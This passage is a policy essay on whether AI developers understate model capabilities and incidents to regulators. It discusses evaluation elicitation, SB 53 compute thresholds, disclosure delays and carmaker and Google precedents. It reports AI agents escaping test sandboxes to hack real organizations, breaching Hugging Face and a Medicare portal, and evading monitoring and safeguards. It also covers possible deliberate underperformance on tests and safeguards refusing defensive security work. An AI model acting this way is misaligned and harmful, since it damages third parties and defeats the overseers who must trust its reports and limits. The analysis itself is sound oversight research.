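Stein-Perlman's second complaint is about elicitation, and his best example involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench on two of its models. Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24. But METR had already run the same part on Sonnet 3.6 and got 0.51.

In Anthropic's tests, the newer model scored 0.03 higher than the older one, while the older model's own score differed by 0.30 depending on who tested it. If METR's methods had raised Sonnet 3.7's score in the same proportion, it would have reached about 0.58. This extrapolation is too crude to rely on, but it shows how little an official could learn about Sonnet 3.7 from a score of 0.24.

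Anthropic had noted in its report that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman presumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, allowed that there might be an acceptable reason for that, and complained that the company hadn't given one.

Google DeepMind recalculated its score after facing a similar problem. In its one test of AI research, it had allowed its model a single attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when DeepMind later allowed several attempts. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, reasoning that a developer can easily improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time. By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting results from single attempts on AI research tasks.

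One reader of Stein-Perlman's post gave a better defense of the companies than they had given. The reader argued that tests like these don't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model that does well on them may still be poor at real work. On that view, a developer can sensibly require a very high score before it calls a model dangerous, and weak elicitation does less harm. A developer that believes this should say so in the report.

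The RE-Bench case is a possible understatement, and there is strong evidence that Anthropic knew the model could score higher, since its own report referred to METR's higher scores. Anthropic's score was far lower than METR's, but both were public. Avoiding expensive safeguards is a plausible motive for reporting a low score, but nothing shows that it affected Anthropic's choice of method. Stein-Perlman called his elicitation examples "cherry-picked", so they can't show how common the problem was. A developer could make a model score low on purpose, but neither Stein-Perlman nor METR accuses a company of this, and nobody has shown that any developer did it in results given to a government.

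### Sixteen employees

By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether its models could work on their own had become too easy for them. In a risk report that February, the company argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

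METR reviewed that part of the report and had access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest available answer in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Eleven people chose it and five did not. Anthropic then wrote to those five to clarify what they had meant, and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

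One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the summary of its original review.

The wide range covered by the lowest answer mattered more than the miscount. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would have chosen the same box. If all fifteen had thought it was 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. An official could not have distinguished that case from one in which nearly all of them were confident that the model was far below the threshold.

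METR also thought the wording might lead employees to understate the model's capabilities. The survey opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Following up only with people who had given worrying answers could have the same effect. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

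METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was right about the risk, but its report didn't give officials good grounds for believing so.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, and prepared a second version of its review that assumed the correction. Anthropic didn't veto the review, though it could have. It had also given METR the information that exposed the miscount, which a company trying to hide a result would be unlikely to do. Anthropic therefore certainly knew the survey answers, but the proven gap between what it knew and what it reported is one answer in sixteen, and the evidence suggests the cause was carelessness.

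The review's timing made it less useful to governments. METR began the review on March 6 and published it on May 8. Between those dates, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than the one METR was reviewing. Neither the risk report nor the review applied to the new model.

### Models that never leave the company

In mid-August, Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that two of the four risk ratings had gone up, though none exceeded "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the company was noticeably less confident in it because its best tests had become too easy.

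Anthropic also disclosed two models it didn't plan to release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "Model 1" was much like Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and that Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even internally. "Model 2" was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intended it for internal use only. Mowshowitz thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world at the time.

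The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, it led by 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz estimated was about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic published both results, but officials who saw only the index would have underrated Model 2's ability to do research, the work that matters most for its successors.

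Kwon and Casper worried about this sort of model, which outsiders can't test and may never hear of. In this case the developer disclosed the model publicly, and Mowshowitz wrote that it had revealed a good deal it did not have to. He added a condition that applies to any such report: "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a chart of the "pretraining loss" of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's own chart in November. He acknowledged that companies rarely share such data.

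In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 drew attention to three points at the end of Anthropic's curve and listed their scores on Anthropic's capability index next to those of the company's best public models.

| Model | Capability index |
|---|---|
| Internal model, August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (public) | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (public) | 179.4 |
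| Internal model, September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 186.3 |

The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The public learned these scores about four months after the first of the internal models existed, three months after the second and a few weeks after the third. Kokotajlo guessed that such delays would be three to nine months.

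The chart also shows that a company can get strong performance from its models when a high score is welcome. According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. In a 2025 test where a high score would have been unwelcome, Anthropic had got less than half the score that METR got from Sonnet 3.6. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a company naturally knows its own models best, but an official reading the results of a dangerous-capability test might ask whether the developer tried as hard as it does for a product launch.

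Even with inside knowledge, developers can't always tell what a model can do. In October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that the company's researchers were about as uncertain as METR was about how to combine it. That supports the view that immature science causes some of the gaps, at least for this question.

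### What the compute threshold missed

California's quarterly summaries of internal risk should cover models like these. Whether the summaries do depends on how many operations were used to train each model, a number that large developers usually keep secret.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic partly broke that habit. Kaplan and a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They said that many had taken considerably fewer and that public estimates had typically been too high.

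Four days earlier, David Sacks had attacked the proposed 10^25 threshold and put the leading models at roughly 10^27, EconoTimes reported. That figure was more than ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. It may still be right for the largest models at other companies, and possibly for one or two of Anthropic's.

Secrecy usually makes a firm look smaller, but here it led outsiders to overestimate how much computation the models took. They could see that the models were good and assumed that good models need enormous amounts of computation. The overestimate misled them about which models the law covered, though not about the models' power, which customers could try for themselves. Anyone who believed that leading models took 10^27 operations would have thought that they all easily exceeded California's threshold of 10^26, but most of one leading developer's new models were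 below it.

Careful outsiders had made the same mistake. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he had estimated the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he decided that several of those models were probably below 10^26. He also noted that "most" allows exceptions, and guessed that the Mythos and Fable models had used more.

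Nesov also guesses that training methods new in 2026 make each operation worth about three of the earlier ones. If so, and if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer with the new methods could match it using 10^26. That model would fall outside SB 53's definition, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run larger than 10^26 operations, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

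Under California's SB 53, a developer's obligations would depend on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. The law uses the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to define both frontier developers and frontier models. A company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, but its smaller models don't become frontier models as a result.

Suppose a company called Torvane trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations two years ago, then found better methods and trained five stronger models with 6 × 10^25 each. The old model makes Torvane a frontier developer, so its staff have whistleblower protection, and if its revenue is high enough it must also publish a safety framework. But only the old model counts as a frontier model, so Torvane could release the five stronger ones without publishing a risk summary, and the duties to report on internal use and incidents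 wouldn't apply to them. A newer company, Merrow, which started with the better methods and has never trained anything above 6 × 10^25, isn't a frontier developer. The European Union's presumption starts at 10^25, so it would cover all of these models.

If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is in Torvane's position. It publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the public loses little for now. But a less forthcoming developer could lawfully publish nothing about a model of the same kind.

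McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that Anthropic had described a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds. He also argued that rules should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of one training run.

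McCandlish claimed that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The agents in that attack were OpenAI's, and he conceded that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so he must have learned this secondhand. If he is right, the threshold excluded what Sam Altman has called the most severe incident OpenAI has seen. A different threshold might not have been enough to bring it under regulation, because California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow.

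McCandlish said Anthropic had kept the figure secret because publishing it would be a competitive disadvantage, but that the question had become too important for secrecy. That is believable, since a rival can learn from the figure how efficient Anthropic's methods are. But the disclosure also helped Anthropic in its argument with Sacks. If frontier models take fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times below them, not a hundred. According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks had asked in October whether 10^25 was "still the frontier", and Anthropic's figures make that harder to answer with a simple yes or no.

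This is an unusual case of understatement. Anthropic knew how many operations each model had taken as soon as training ended. Outsiders knew less about how far the law reached, and their estimates for the models tended to be too high. A desire to avoid regulation is a poor explanation, because Anthropic spent the second half of the year asking for a threshold that would cover more of its models. However, it argued for that threshold for about six months without publishing the best evidence for it.

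Kaplan's essay also describes how a developer might be tempted to look weak. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan objected that customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer facing such a limit could let its loss look worse at almost no cost. To look weaker on a general capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

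Loss can mislead regulators even when developers report it honestly, because it doesn't reflect the later stage of training that taught recent models to reason through problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index to o3's 149. A limit on loss set between those two figures would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

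### Late to find out or late to tell

A developer may report an incident late because its staff did not notice it, or because they noticed and kept quiet. Outsiders see the same months of silence in both cases. Only keeping quiet is clearly understatement, although a developer that had good reason to look and chose not to is open to the same charge.

Break-ins by Anthropic's models are the best-documented example of late discovery. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported on July 31 that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organization.

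The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In each case, Anthropic had set a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The scenario was fictional, but the models reached real machines and got in by basic means such as guessing weak passwords.

The earliest break-in dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice it. It published within days of noticing and contacted the organizations. Two had not detected the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

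If each of the three cases was confined to one of the 141,000 runs, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. A random check of half the runs would still have missed all three about one time in eight. Spot checks are therefore nearly useless for events this rare, which partly excuses the delay, but Anthropic could have searched specifically for internet access in April. Mowshowitz made the sharper point that Anthropic relies on its monitoring when it argues that it would notice a model going badly wrong, yet it noticed these cases only after a rival's embarrassment prompted it to look.

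*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed another problem that the company had discovered late. For eleven months, there had been a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. The February report had therefore given readers too favorable a picture, though Anthropic had believed it was accurate.

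OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal is harder to classify. One of its agents got into the portal in June 2026, and the government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Outsiders heard |
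|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April 2026 | Late July 2026 | By July 30, 2026 |
| Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | Over eleven months | By mid-August 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI's Medicare breach | June 2026 | Unclear | September 2026 |

If OpenAI's staff knew of the breach in June, they did not tell a government for three months that an AI agent had been inside one of its systems. That silence would be a form of understatement, whatever the motive. If they found the breach in September, they were late in the same way as Anthropic. Late discovery is plausible because the breach surfaced during a review of past agent activity that Altman said had "not been as fast as we would have liked". To settle the question, an investigator would need to know when someone at OpenAI first read the log.

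Other cases took about as long to emerge. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

*Scoop*, an Axios report from September 26, gave a much larger number (Mills, 2026). Mills's sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The models had got around safeguards, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Many incidents had not become public.

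The two numbers measure different things, however. Mills's figure includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, but in those experiments the model couldn't finish its task any other way. Totals also grow with the amount of testing. A company that flags 2 percent of 500,000 test runs has 10,000 cases to read.

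The companies clearly knew much more than they had published, but a good deal of the unpublished material was probably trivial, and they were still sorting through it. Mills gives no evidence that either company was holding cases back to avoid regulation. But some cases were serious. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and had tried to hack US government websites. OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most capable models, a step it would have had reason to avoid if it wanted regulators to think nothing was wrong.

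Hardly any of these incidents would have been reportable in California, because so few involved injury or catastrophic harm. A developer could have thousands of them on file, report none to the state and still comply fully with the law. New York's test depends on what a developer had reason to believe, and it isn't obvious whether that covers facts in a log nobody has read. If it doesn't, a developer that reads fewer logs has less to report, just as one that skips a test has no result to report. Anthropic did read its logs, found break-ins that two of the three victims had never noticed, and received bad press for them.

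## Whether understatement delays regulation

A developer benefits from not reading its logs only if officials who know less make weaker rules or make them later. Officials also delay for reasons unrelated to what firms tell them.

### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting while harm may grow. It is acute for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

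Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion and prevent an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the accident is more than 4 percent likely. A firm could stop the rule by persuading an official to lower the estimated likelihood from 6 percent to 3 percent. Lowering it from 60 percent to 30 percent would mislead the official far more, but the rule would still be worth its cost. Understatement should therefore matter most when the evidence leaves officials close to undecided.

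Researchers who blame understatement for a late rule have to show that a firm played down a fact, that the regulator believed the firm's account, and that the rule would otherwise have come sooner or been stronger. The firm's records can show what it knew, and officials' memos or published reasons can show what they believed. But no document records what officials would have done with better information, so researchers have to look for a comparison.

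Around 1970, American car companies came under two sets of federal rules that demanded technology they didn't yet have, one on exhaust and one on crash protection. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, consider this close to an ideal natural experiment. The companies fought both sets of rules. They went on to build much cleaner cars, while the crash rules changed course repeatedly and, many experts argue, missed their goals. Researchers disagree about why the exhaust rules did better. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave thought the difference lay in the agencies, because the exhaust regulator depended on Congress for delays and the safety regulator could grant its own. Lee and colleagues replied that the two technologies also differed in complexity, which Gerard and Lave had not examined.

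### The carmakers and the 1975 standards

The exhaust rules are still a good test because the regulator published detailed reasons for delaying them. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) note in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that Congress deliberately set limits that existing technology could not meet. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year if, among other conditions, effective technology was unavailable and the companies had tried in good faith to meet them.

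In 1972, executives of General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the EPA that their cars could not meet the standards and asked for at least another year, *Time* reported. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, refused. Four companies appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court sent the decision back to him. Judge Leventhal wrote in *International Harvester Company* that wrongly refusing a delay would be riskier than wrongly granting one. Ruckelshaus granted a one-year delay in April.

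The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) gives his reasons, which show that he did not simply believe the carmakers. All of them had said that catalytic converters, which burn off pollutants in the exhaust, were not yet good enough. His staff adjusted the companies' own test data and estimated the share of each company's sales that could meet the standards with 95 percent confidence. The estimates were 93 percent for GM, 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent for American Motors and zero for Chrysler.

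Much of the carmakers' case rested on how often catalysts failed in tests. Chrysler reported failure rates of up to 40 percent. Ruckelshaus found that the companies had often counted any physical damage as a failure. The damage was real, but counting it this way made the technology look much worse than it was. His staff compared five melted or cracked catalysts from Ford's tests with fourteen intact ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide.

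Ruckelshaus's concern was production. GM and Ford warned that fitting catalysts to ten million cars at once, without a trial year, could halt assembly lines. He wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, since they had an interest in "painting a dark picture". But a company that made catalyst parts gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and another agreed more mildly, although both stood to lose sales from a delay. He therefore required catalysts on cars sold in California, about a tenth of the market, and set looser limits elsewhere that most models could meet without catalysts.

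Chrysler best fits the charge of holding back on purpose. It spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emissions control as Ford and GM did, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it passed over Engelhard, whose catalysts had the best record in its tests, for a supplier whose catalyst it had never tested in a car. The choice saved about $5 a car. An Engelhard representative testified that Chrysler had also resented Engelhard's aggressive testimony to the EPA the previous year. Ruckelshaus could not establish this, but he did find that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money. He accepted its good faith "with serious reservations", mainly because a finding against it could have closed the company in 1975 and put innocent people out of work.

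The one-year delay grew into a much longer one.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | National limit in 1975 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | Original limit in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | Original limit in 1981, with waivers for about a third of cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | Looser limit of 1.0 in 1981 |

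Disbelief in the technology explains little of the delay. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record in 1975 noted that carmakers had already won two reprieves, although research by the EPA and the National Academy of Sciences left little doubt that the standards were feasible. Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor at the EPA, then granted another year. Time's *The Catalyst Backfires* reported that his main reason was the agency's own conclusion that catalytic converters might emit sulfuric acid. Congress wrote the later dates into law in 1977.

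The companies did more than the looser limits were meant to require. Chen and colleagues report that only 15 percent of 1975 models lacked catalysts, partly because buyers wanted better mileage after the oil embargo and catalysts allowed it. The fear of putting catalysts on nearly every car at once therefore looks exaggerated in hindsight, although those cars had to meet only the looser limits. Honda had shown by then that a small car could meet the 1975 standards without a catalyst, and it dropped its request for a delay, according to Time's *Honda Comes Clean*. Ruckelshaus thought American factories would need well over five years to switch to Honda's engine. The claim that nobody could meet the standards in time was thus false for Honda, mostly false for GM, and true for Chrysler, partly because of Chrysler's own choices.

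The industry's cost forecasts were also less reliable than the government's. Chen and colleagues cite an EPA comparison in which the agency's estimates were within about 20 percent of actual costs. The manufacturers' estimates ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high, so their errors did not always favor them.

### Winning a delay by doing less research

If companies haven't prepared for a rule, enforcing it can hurt everyone else, as Ruckelshaus's difficulty with Chrysler illustrates. Kleit (1988) analyzed this problem in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, and Yao (1988) applied game theory to the car industry's version of it in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*.

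Suppose a standard would bring cleaner air worth $3 billion. Complying with today's technology would cost the industry $5 billion, but $0.5 billion of research would reduce that to $2 billion. If the industry does the research, it pays $2.5 billion in total, and society gains a net $0.5 billion. If it doesn't, the rule still costs $2 billion more than it is worth when the deadline arrives, so the regulator's sensible choice is to drop it, and the industry pays nothing.

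An industry that expects this will do the research only if it thinks the regulator will probably enforce the rule anyway. With these numbers, the chance of enforcement has to be above one half, because half of $5 billion is $2.5 billion, the cost of complying. A regulator that could bind itself in advance to enforcing the rule would solve the problem, but a new administrator or a new Congress can usually change the deadline.

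Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarizes Yao's result that an industry deciding on research jointly will do too little of it if the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much progress the industry could make. High costs at the deadline might mean that the problem was hard or that nobody had tried. In 1969 the Justice Department accused carmakers of this kind of joint restraint, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution controls. They settled the case that year.

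In Puller's own model, competition can reverse this incentive. A company that can comply cheaply may want a strict rule because it raises its rivals' costs. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. Such competition makes it harder for a whole industry to stay silent, since one company with a better product can expose the rest, as Honda did.

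### Where the likeness to AI fails

Carmakers understated their ability to comply with a rule, whereas an AI developer that understates its models' capabilities is understating the danger that makes a rule necessary. Carmakers also lost little by neglecting research on cleaner exhaust, because few people bought a car for that reason. AI developers sell capability, so they have a strong incentive to keep improving it.

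Yao's argument applies better to safeguards. If a law required models that nobody could trick into helping with an attack, a developer could spend very little on the problem and then truthfully report that it had no solution. Officials could check for this by comparing what each company spent, as Ruckelshaus did.

The EPA also had far better tools than AI regulators have. Congress had set the limits in grams per mile, and a manufacturer had to run a test car for 50,000 miles to show that it met them. The agency subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler's documents, and it could question suppliers who wanted the rule to take effect. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 produced technical knowledge that others could also use. AI has no agreed unit of danger, and a test can show only a lower bound on a model's capability.

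The length of any delay is also harder to establish for AI, because Congress has never set a deadline for general AI safety rules. The Clean Air Act contained a deadline, so anyone can count how many years late the standards were.

### Google's eleven years

The FTC closed its inquiry into Google's search practices in January 2013. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. The ruling came more than eleven and a half years after the FTC closed its inquiry, and litigation took up almost four of those years.

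The FTC's 2013 decision suggests that Google's understatement of its size was not why officials waited. The commissioners accepted that Google's changes to its search results could plausibly count as improvements to the product, and they closed the case although their staff had recommended suing over some of Google's conduct. Staff and commissioners had access to the same investigation but disagreed about what to do. Outside firms were also publishing estimates of Google's market share throughout.

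*Google's hidden empire*, by Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), blames economic doctrine. Its main example is Google's purchase of the advertising technology company DoubleClick, which the FTC cleared in 2007 and the European Commission in 2008. Other companies had warned both authorities that Google would use its position in one part of online advertising to dominate the rest. Economists at the FTC listed five conditions that would all have to hold for such a strategy to be profitable. The European Commission concluded that Google lacked the market power to shut out competitors in online advertising as a whole. In April 2025, an American court found that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the advertising technology business.

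Blankertz works for an organization that campaigns against monopolies, and a merger review differs from the search case. Still, in the DoubleClick review, officials received an accurate warning and set it aside on theoretical grounds. Google's influence is part of this explanation, because it hired economic consultants who argued that the merger was harmless. But this was open advocacy, which officials were free to reject.

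Most of the delay therefore seems to come from legal and economic doctrine, the FTC's decision in 2013 and the pace of the courts. The chats Google deleted may have contained evidence that would have sped up a case, but Mehta ruled against the company without them. Nobody has shown that Google's account of its own size delayed the suit or the judgment.

### The rush of June 2026

The federal government went from having few AI rules to improvising them within weeks. In June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable, citing cybersecurity, according to NPR's account in *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, published by Michigan Public. Two weeks later, the government and Anthropic agreed that the model could return, after Anthropic had added a safeguard that it admitted would reject some harmless requests.

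On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

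Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, published on July 10, quoted experts who thought the government could have avoided the scramble over Fable. It began when Amazon reported a way to "jailbreak" an Anthropic model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and the government responded with export controls. President Biden had required developers to share safety test results, including whether people could jailbreak their models. President Trump scrapped that requirement, so officials and companies had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common standard might have made the export controls unnecessary.

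Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blamed a lack of expertise and money. He said fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. CAISI, the federal testing center, had a budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI plan. Altman disagreed with the gloomy account and called the talks "a very productive process".

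Restoring Biden's requirement might not have been enough. Officials would have learned that jailbreaks existed, but they would still have needed to agree on which ones mattered. None of the critics Axios quoted accused developers of hiding what their models could do. Anthropic had announced in April that a closely related model was exceptionally good at hacking. The government therefore had about two months' notice of the danger but still lacked a procedure.

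### Why there were no federal rules earlier

Ideology is the cause of delay with the clearest evidence. Biden based his reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, and Republicans and AI companies saw this as overreach. Trump then removed the rule as part of a promise to deregulate, choosing to give up a source of information about AI capabilities.

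Open lobbying probably contributed to the delay too, although its effect is harder to isolate. AI companies publicly asked for lighter rules, as OpenAI did in its 2025 proposals to the White House. But Congress has also failed to act in areas where the facts were much clearer. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that other countries had passed privacy rules, updated their competition laws and given researchers access to data. "We didn't do any of it," he said. Congress couldn't pass a privacy law after years of public scandals, so it might not have passed an AI law even with perfect information.

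The argument about China doesn't depend on officials thinking American models are weak. An official who fears losing a race may resist rules more strongly after learning how powerful the technology is. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would do better to exaggerate its models' capabilities to that official than to understate them.

Genuine uncertainty also held officials back, and Congress passed no comprehensive safety law even after several companies acknowledged possible danger in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

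The administration's reversal is the best argument that information matters. It took office promising to deregulate, and by June 2026 it was deciding which customers could use a model. Its officials seem to have changed course largely because they learned how well the newest models could hack. If so, they might have acted earlier had they known earlier. But for understatement to have caused the delay, some developer must have had such a model well before April 2026 and kept quiet about it to avoid rules, and no evidence of that has come to light.

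### When silence costs the firm

Officials who discover a danger late have less time to design a response and less reason to trust the firm. Suppose a developer saves $50 million a year in compliance costs for two years by staying silent about a danger, but would lose $2 billion from a suspension if officials found out. Staying silent then saves the developer money on average only if the chance of discovery is below 5 percent.

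US carmakers may have misjudged how much understating their capability would delay regulation. In 1964, an industry spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that effective progress was possible "only when the specifics of the problem have been defined". In 1969, the companies agreed at the White House to clean-car goals for 1980. Congress lost patience the next year and set the deadline for 1975. But the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits took effect in 1980 and 1981, so the industry regained most of the time it had lost.

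Hasty rules can also have side effects. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models. The models refused because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told NPR that White House restrictions had made American models harder to use for defense. The episode shows that a rushed response can do harm, but it doesn't show that concealment provoked the response, because Anthropic had not hidden Fable's abilities.

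There is little evidence so far that late discovery itself brings harsher rules. The White House settled its voluntary hacking tests just after the break-ins became public, but Trump's executive order in June had already set a deadline of August 1. Australia is a more likely example. It learned of the Medicare breach three months late, and Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown. But the breach might have prompted one even if OpenAI had reported it the same day.

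## How governments can check what firms tell them

Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI eventually told it. A government that wants to depend less on a developer's candor can require regular reports, compare them with what the company tells investors, send in outside testers, have an auditor trace how the company uses its computers, or protect employees who report concerns. The table roughly rates how well each check would catch the five forms of understatement if it worked as intended.

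| Check | False statement | Silence | Flattering measure | Not looking | Pointing to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and registration | Only if someone verifies them | If the law asks for the missing fact | No | No | If the rival reports too |
| Comparison with investor statements | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Testers inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
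| Audited compute accounts | About computing only | Yes, for hidden models | No | Partly | No |
| Staff who speak up | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

### Reports and registration

California's SB 53 relies mainly on reports. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, Singer and colleagues describe a division of labor in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

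California has done much less about verification than about disclosure. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarizes two laws about auditors that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, and the state has until May 2027 to decide who qualifies. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

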